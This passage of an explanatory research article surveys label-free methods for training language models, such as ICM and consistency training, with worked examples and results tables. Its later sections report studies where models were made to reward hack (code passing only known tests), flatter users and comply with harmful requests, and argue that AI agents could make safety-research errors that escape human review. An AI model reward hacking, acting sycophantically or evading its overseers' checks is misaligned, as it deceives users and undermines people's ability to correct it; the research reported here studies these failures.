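|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| 7 billion | 32.1% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| 14 billion | 32.7% | 51.4% | 58.8% | 59.6% |

EMPO performed nearly as well as training with gold labels, but putting five examples in the prompt produced much of the same gain, and all of it on the smallest model. EMPO's advantage over the five-example prompt was 3.3 points on the 7-billion-parameter model and 7.4 points on the largest.

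These tests also differ from open-ended work. The researchers left out questions with long reference answers, and the exam is multiple-choice. Two essays rarely imply each other in full. If all 12 essays ended up in separate groups, each would get a reward of 1/12 and the model would learn nothing. A program could compare only the essays' verdicts, but that would ignore the reasoning, which may be what the developer most needs to assess.

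### Turning a judgement into a claim

The other approach has the model label claims as true or false, which avoids comparing essays. For example, a developer can show the model two replies to a user and have it label the claim "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". A developer can also turn a proposed solution to a problem into a claim.

A program can count these labels, but a vote on each claim may not be very useful. With only two options, all wrong votes go to the same label, so a wrong answer that wins always has at least half the votes. The task may also be unclear to the model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, untrained Llama models given no examples labelled such claims with about 48% to 60% accuracy on three tests.

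The same 2025 paper proposes an alternative called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that make sense together across many claims.

### How ICM scores a set of labels

The first part of the score is mutual predictability. For each claim, the program puts all the other claims and their labels into the model's prompt, and records the probability the model gives to the label in question. It then adds up the logarithms:

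P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

Here D is the whole labelled set, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. P(D) is high when the labels seem to follow one rule that the model can infer from the examples.

The second part, I(D), counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as true. The full score is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

The weight α usually starts at 50.

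The example below uses four claims: 17 + 25 = 42, 17 + 25 = 32, 38 + 14 = 52 and 38 + 14 = 42. It assumes we know that exactly one answer to each sum is right. The probabilities are invented, and the program counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels, in order | Probability of each label, given the other three | α × P(D) | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
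| True, true, true, true | 0.9 | −21.1 | 4 | −25.1 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.7 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.3 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |

The correct labels score highest. Labelling everything true is just as predictable and scores lower only because it creates contradictions. This is ICM's equivalent of the model that answers 1 to every question. The labels in the third row are all wrong, but they consistently follow the rule of adding digits without carrying. They score lower because the model predicts labels based on this rule less well than labels based on ordinary addition.

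A thousand claims have far too many possible labellings to score them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled. The program can also return to a labelled claim, which lets it correct early mistakes.
3. Give the claim the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
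4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

The last rule stops the search from getting stuck with a poor early set of labels. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the first step and a 33% chance at the hundredth. When the search ends, the developer fine-tunes the model on the labels.

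ICM compares labels across questions, whereas voting compares attempts at one question. ICM can therefore give a claim a different label from the one the model would give it in isolation. If ICM settles on a wrong rule, the resulting errors all follow from that rule, whereas the wrong majorities in votes on two questions may be unrelated.

### What ICM achieved

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on four kinds of labels: ICM's labels, gold labels from answer keys, human labels from one annotator per example, and labels chosen by majority vote over ten samples from GPT-4o.

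| Task | Gold or human labels | GPT-4o's majority labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which Alpaca reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (gold) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM's labels beat the votes of a stronger model on all four tasks. On Alpaca, a set of user requests with two replies each, they also beat the human labels.

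The team then used the method to train an assistant. They used ICM to label 6,000 comparisons from the data for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to label the rest of the nearly 400,000 examples. A final reward model trained on all of these scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while one trained on human labels scored 72.2%. The team trained an assistant with each reward model, and the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of their head-to-head comparisons. A third reward model, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged these comparisons, so the 60% measures that model's preferences. Both assistants were far behind the public Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training.

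In another test, the researchers corrupted gold labels at random until they were only as accurate as ICM's. ICM's labels still worked better as examples in a prompt. This seems to conflict with the finding that shared errors do more harm than random ones. Labels that follow one rule probably make the task clearer than labels with random mistakes. Following one rule helps when the model's rule is nearly right, as it was on these tests, but could do harm when the rule is wrong.

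### How much of the method is necessary?

Much simpler methods do almost as well. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put examples with random labels in the prompt. This recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between prompts with no examples and prompts with many gold-labeled examples. The randomly labeled examples showed the model the task's format and subject. The team then used the model's labels from each round as examples for the next, and removed contradictions between rounds. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap without a search for mutual predictability.

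One of ICM's best results, on TruthfulQA, also has a flaw. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the rule for finding contradictions used the gold labels. It required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their gold labels matched. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about Europe's largest city that isn't a capital. The program could only mark all four true or all four false, and since they can't all be true, the rule revealed that they were all false.

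The same team had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the program had labelled 256 examples. The search also takes a lot of computation. Each step has to check every label collected so far, so labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 passes through the model.

More data widened the gap between gold labels and the simple methods. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, gold labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points. The label-free methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50–55%, close to guessing. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger gold-label runs taught the model something new, while the label-free methods could only bring out what it had already learned. They did not test ICM at this scale.

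### Coherence as regularisation

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that when no one supplies the right answers, they come from pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model. The program calculates this one answer at a time, using the probability of the first, then of the second given the first, and so on. The model needs few extra bits of information to describe a coherent set.

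This makes coherence a form of regularisation, which means penalising complicated explanations so that a model doesn't fit accidents in its data. With N gold labels, Qiu and colleagues choose the set of answers π that maximises

(accuracy on the gold labels) − √[(−2 log₂ P(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

P(π) is the probability of the whole set under the pretrained model, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If N is 1,000 and δ is 5%, a set that takes 15 bits to describe has a penalty of about 13 percentage points, and one that takes 75 bits has a penalty of about 28 points. If both sets fit the gold labels equally well, the simpler one has the higher guaranteed accuracy on new questions.

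The researchers prove that the best guarantee of this type comes from the prior closest to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest one available in practice. The method should therefore work when the model's prior fits the subject, and fail when pretraining has made a falsehood more probable under that prior than the truth.

The theorem applies only loosely to ICM. It assumes some gold labels, and as N approaches zero the penalty grows without limit, so the guarantee disappears. For training with no labels, the paper offers a conjecture. ICM also scores each label given all the others. In the earlier example, scoring labels one at a time would heavily penalize the first label that treats 17 + 25 = 32 as true. ICM scores that label given others that follow the same odd rule, so it gives less protection against errors that support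 one another.

### The concept has to be salient

ICM can only find a concept that already stands out to the model. To show this, its developers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's concept of a good poem. Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept in their summary of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, that people still have to supply a task description or a set of principles.

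Results may be worse if a different concept stands out more than the intended one. Canavan and colleagues added irrelevant features to GSM8K solutions and tested a range of label-free methods, including the repeated prompting that had rivalled ICM. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, but most methods lost more than 10 points when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions. When the team asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than they matched accuracy.

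They also mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but every label-free method had about the same confidence in both. A developer who turned research questions into true-or-false claims could therefore get confident labels for claims that are too vague to be true or false.

### Consistency training on models with known flaws

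A task such as writing a helpful reply also depends on how the model tends to behave, which consistency training can change. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four flaws, then applied consistency training and measured the flaw again.

Five of the seven methods made new training examples from the model's own responses:

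- keeping the response the model was most confident in, out of three
- generating responses in several ways and letting a separate ranking model choose
- keeping a response only if it agreed with the model's answer in another format
- asking the model to improve its first draft
- asking the model to score its response, and training on both

The other two methods used pairs of prompts, one of which contained a cue likely to trigger the flaw. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) taught the model to give the same response with the cue as without it. Activation consistency training (ACT) taught it to keep its internal activations the same. None of the seven methods uses a majority-vote reward, so the results are indirect evidence about that kind of training.

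| Flaw | Example | Runs in which the flaw shrank, all methods | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Writing code that passes only the known tests | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful behaviour that spreads from training on risky financial advice | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | Rating a restaurant by whether the review mentions ambiance | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
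| Sycophancy | Confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Reward hacking often fell and sycophancy usually rose, but results varied by method. Judging by the run counts, the 63% for reward hacking seems to include ACT and BCT, which reduced it in 39 of 40 runs. If so, the other five methods reduced it in only slightly more than half of their runs. Among those five, the ranking model and the improved drafts did best, each reducing it in about three quarters of runs. For sycophancy, the ranking model came closest to neutral, reducing it in 42% of runs.

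Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in versions that already had instruction training. In the largest models, emergent misalignment disappeared and reward hacking grew, though the researchers ran each of those settings only once.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle habits and strengthens stable ones. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. When two models of different sizes were given the same prompts, their responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

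In a control experiment, training on a single response per prompt, with no selection, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Choosing the most confident response raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and using improved drafts raised it by 7.8. So training on the model's own text may be enough to weaken some flaws, while selecting or rewriting responses strengthens sycophancy. But picking responses with an outside reward model produced a similar pattern, so the problem isn't unique to training a model on its own consensus.

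A consensus reward will probably amplify a flaw that appears in the most popular group of responses. If seven of twelve replies flatter the user in the same way and five offer different honest criticisms, the flattering replies win the vote. A developer should therefore test for such flaws before and after training, including those the training wasn't meant to affect. In 489 of 494 runs, consistency training made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, although the average score was still low, at 0.113.

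### When people's judgement is flawed too

An expert audit is the main safeguard against wrong consensus labels, but it works only if experts can recognise the right answer given enough time. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe tasks where experts can't. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The hard ones are those "for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

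Their main example is research on whether an advanced AI system is safe. Researchers can't release the system in a dangerous setting just to see what happens, so they run substitute tests and judge how much the results mean. They must then combine many results into one estimate of risk. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be close to 10%.

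Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could make these errors harder to find, even without trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Scientists usually correct errors through later experiments, as physicists did when they abandoned the idea that light travels through an invisible ether. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe, they may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

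The paper is an argument about future research, and it doesn't measure how often such errors occur. Still, the consequences for an audit are easy to work out. Suppose experts judge 100 true-or-false claims and get 20 wrong. An auditor uses their answers to check the consensus labels of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims it gets wrong | 25 | 5 |
| Of those, claims the experts also get wrong | 15 | 0 |
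| Claims on which it disagrees with the experts | 15 | 25 |

The audit gives model A an error rate of 15% and model B an error rate of 25%, but the true rates are 25% and 5%. Model A is worse but scores better because it shares the experts' mistakes. Auditing more claims would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Asking more experts would help if they erred for different reasons, but not if they all learned the same mistaken rule.

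Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, apply ICM to moral judgements, partly because competing moral frameworks and widespread biases make it hard to construct correct labels. Any benchmark used to score the results needs labels too, so it has the same problem.

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on substitute tasks with known answers. One kind is easy for specialists to judge but hard for everyone else. Another uses finished research whose results were published after the model's training cutoff. A developer could adapt either kind to consensus labels by asking non-specialists to audit the labels and comparing the audit with the known answers. This would show how wrong a flawed audit can be, although the real task might involve different mistakes.

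### Is it enough to beat human labels?

Supporters of label-free training can reply that if human judgement is systematically flawed, the model's labels only need to be better than the human labels they replace.

The blog-post task supports this most clearly. Human annotators identified the male author 60% of the time, and a model trained on ICM's labels did so about 80% of the time. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the test didn't depend on the annotators' judgement. The Alpaca result is weaker evidence because its test labels came from a majority vote of four people. ICM's 2.5-point lead shows that it predicted the majority view better than labels from single annotators did. Any bias the annotators shared would count as correct.

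In a later test reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet did worse on average when trained on 5,000 ICM labels than on 5,000 high-quality human labels. On two difficult parts of the test, most reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on human labels scored 66%. But training on 5,000 ICM labels gave results 6% better than training on only 512 human labels. So ICM may be the better choice when good human labels are too expensive to collect in large numbers.

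The reply is also only about accuracy, but fewer mistakes can do more damage if they are shared. A developer also can't confirm that the new labels are better without a source of truth besides the human judgements in question.

The most important case is when the model knows both the truth and what people want to hear, and the two differ. In an online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Fabien Roger, a co-author of the follow-up work, said his enthusiasm would depend on how the method performs in that case. The experiment with a character who agrees with one solution is fairly close to it, and most label-free methods did worse there. TruthfulQA would be a better test because it targets popular falsehoods, but someone would have to repeat the experiment without gold labels in the consistency rule.
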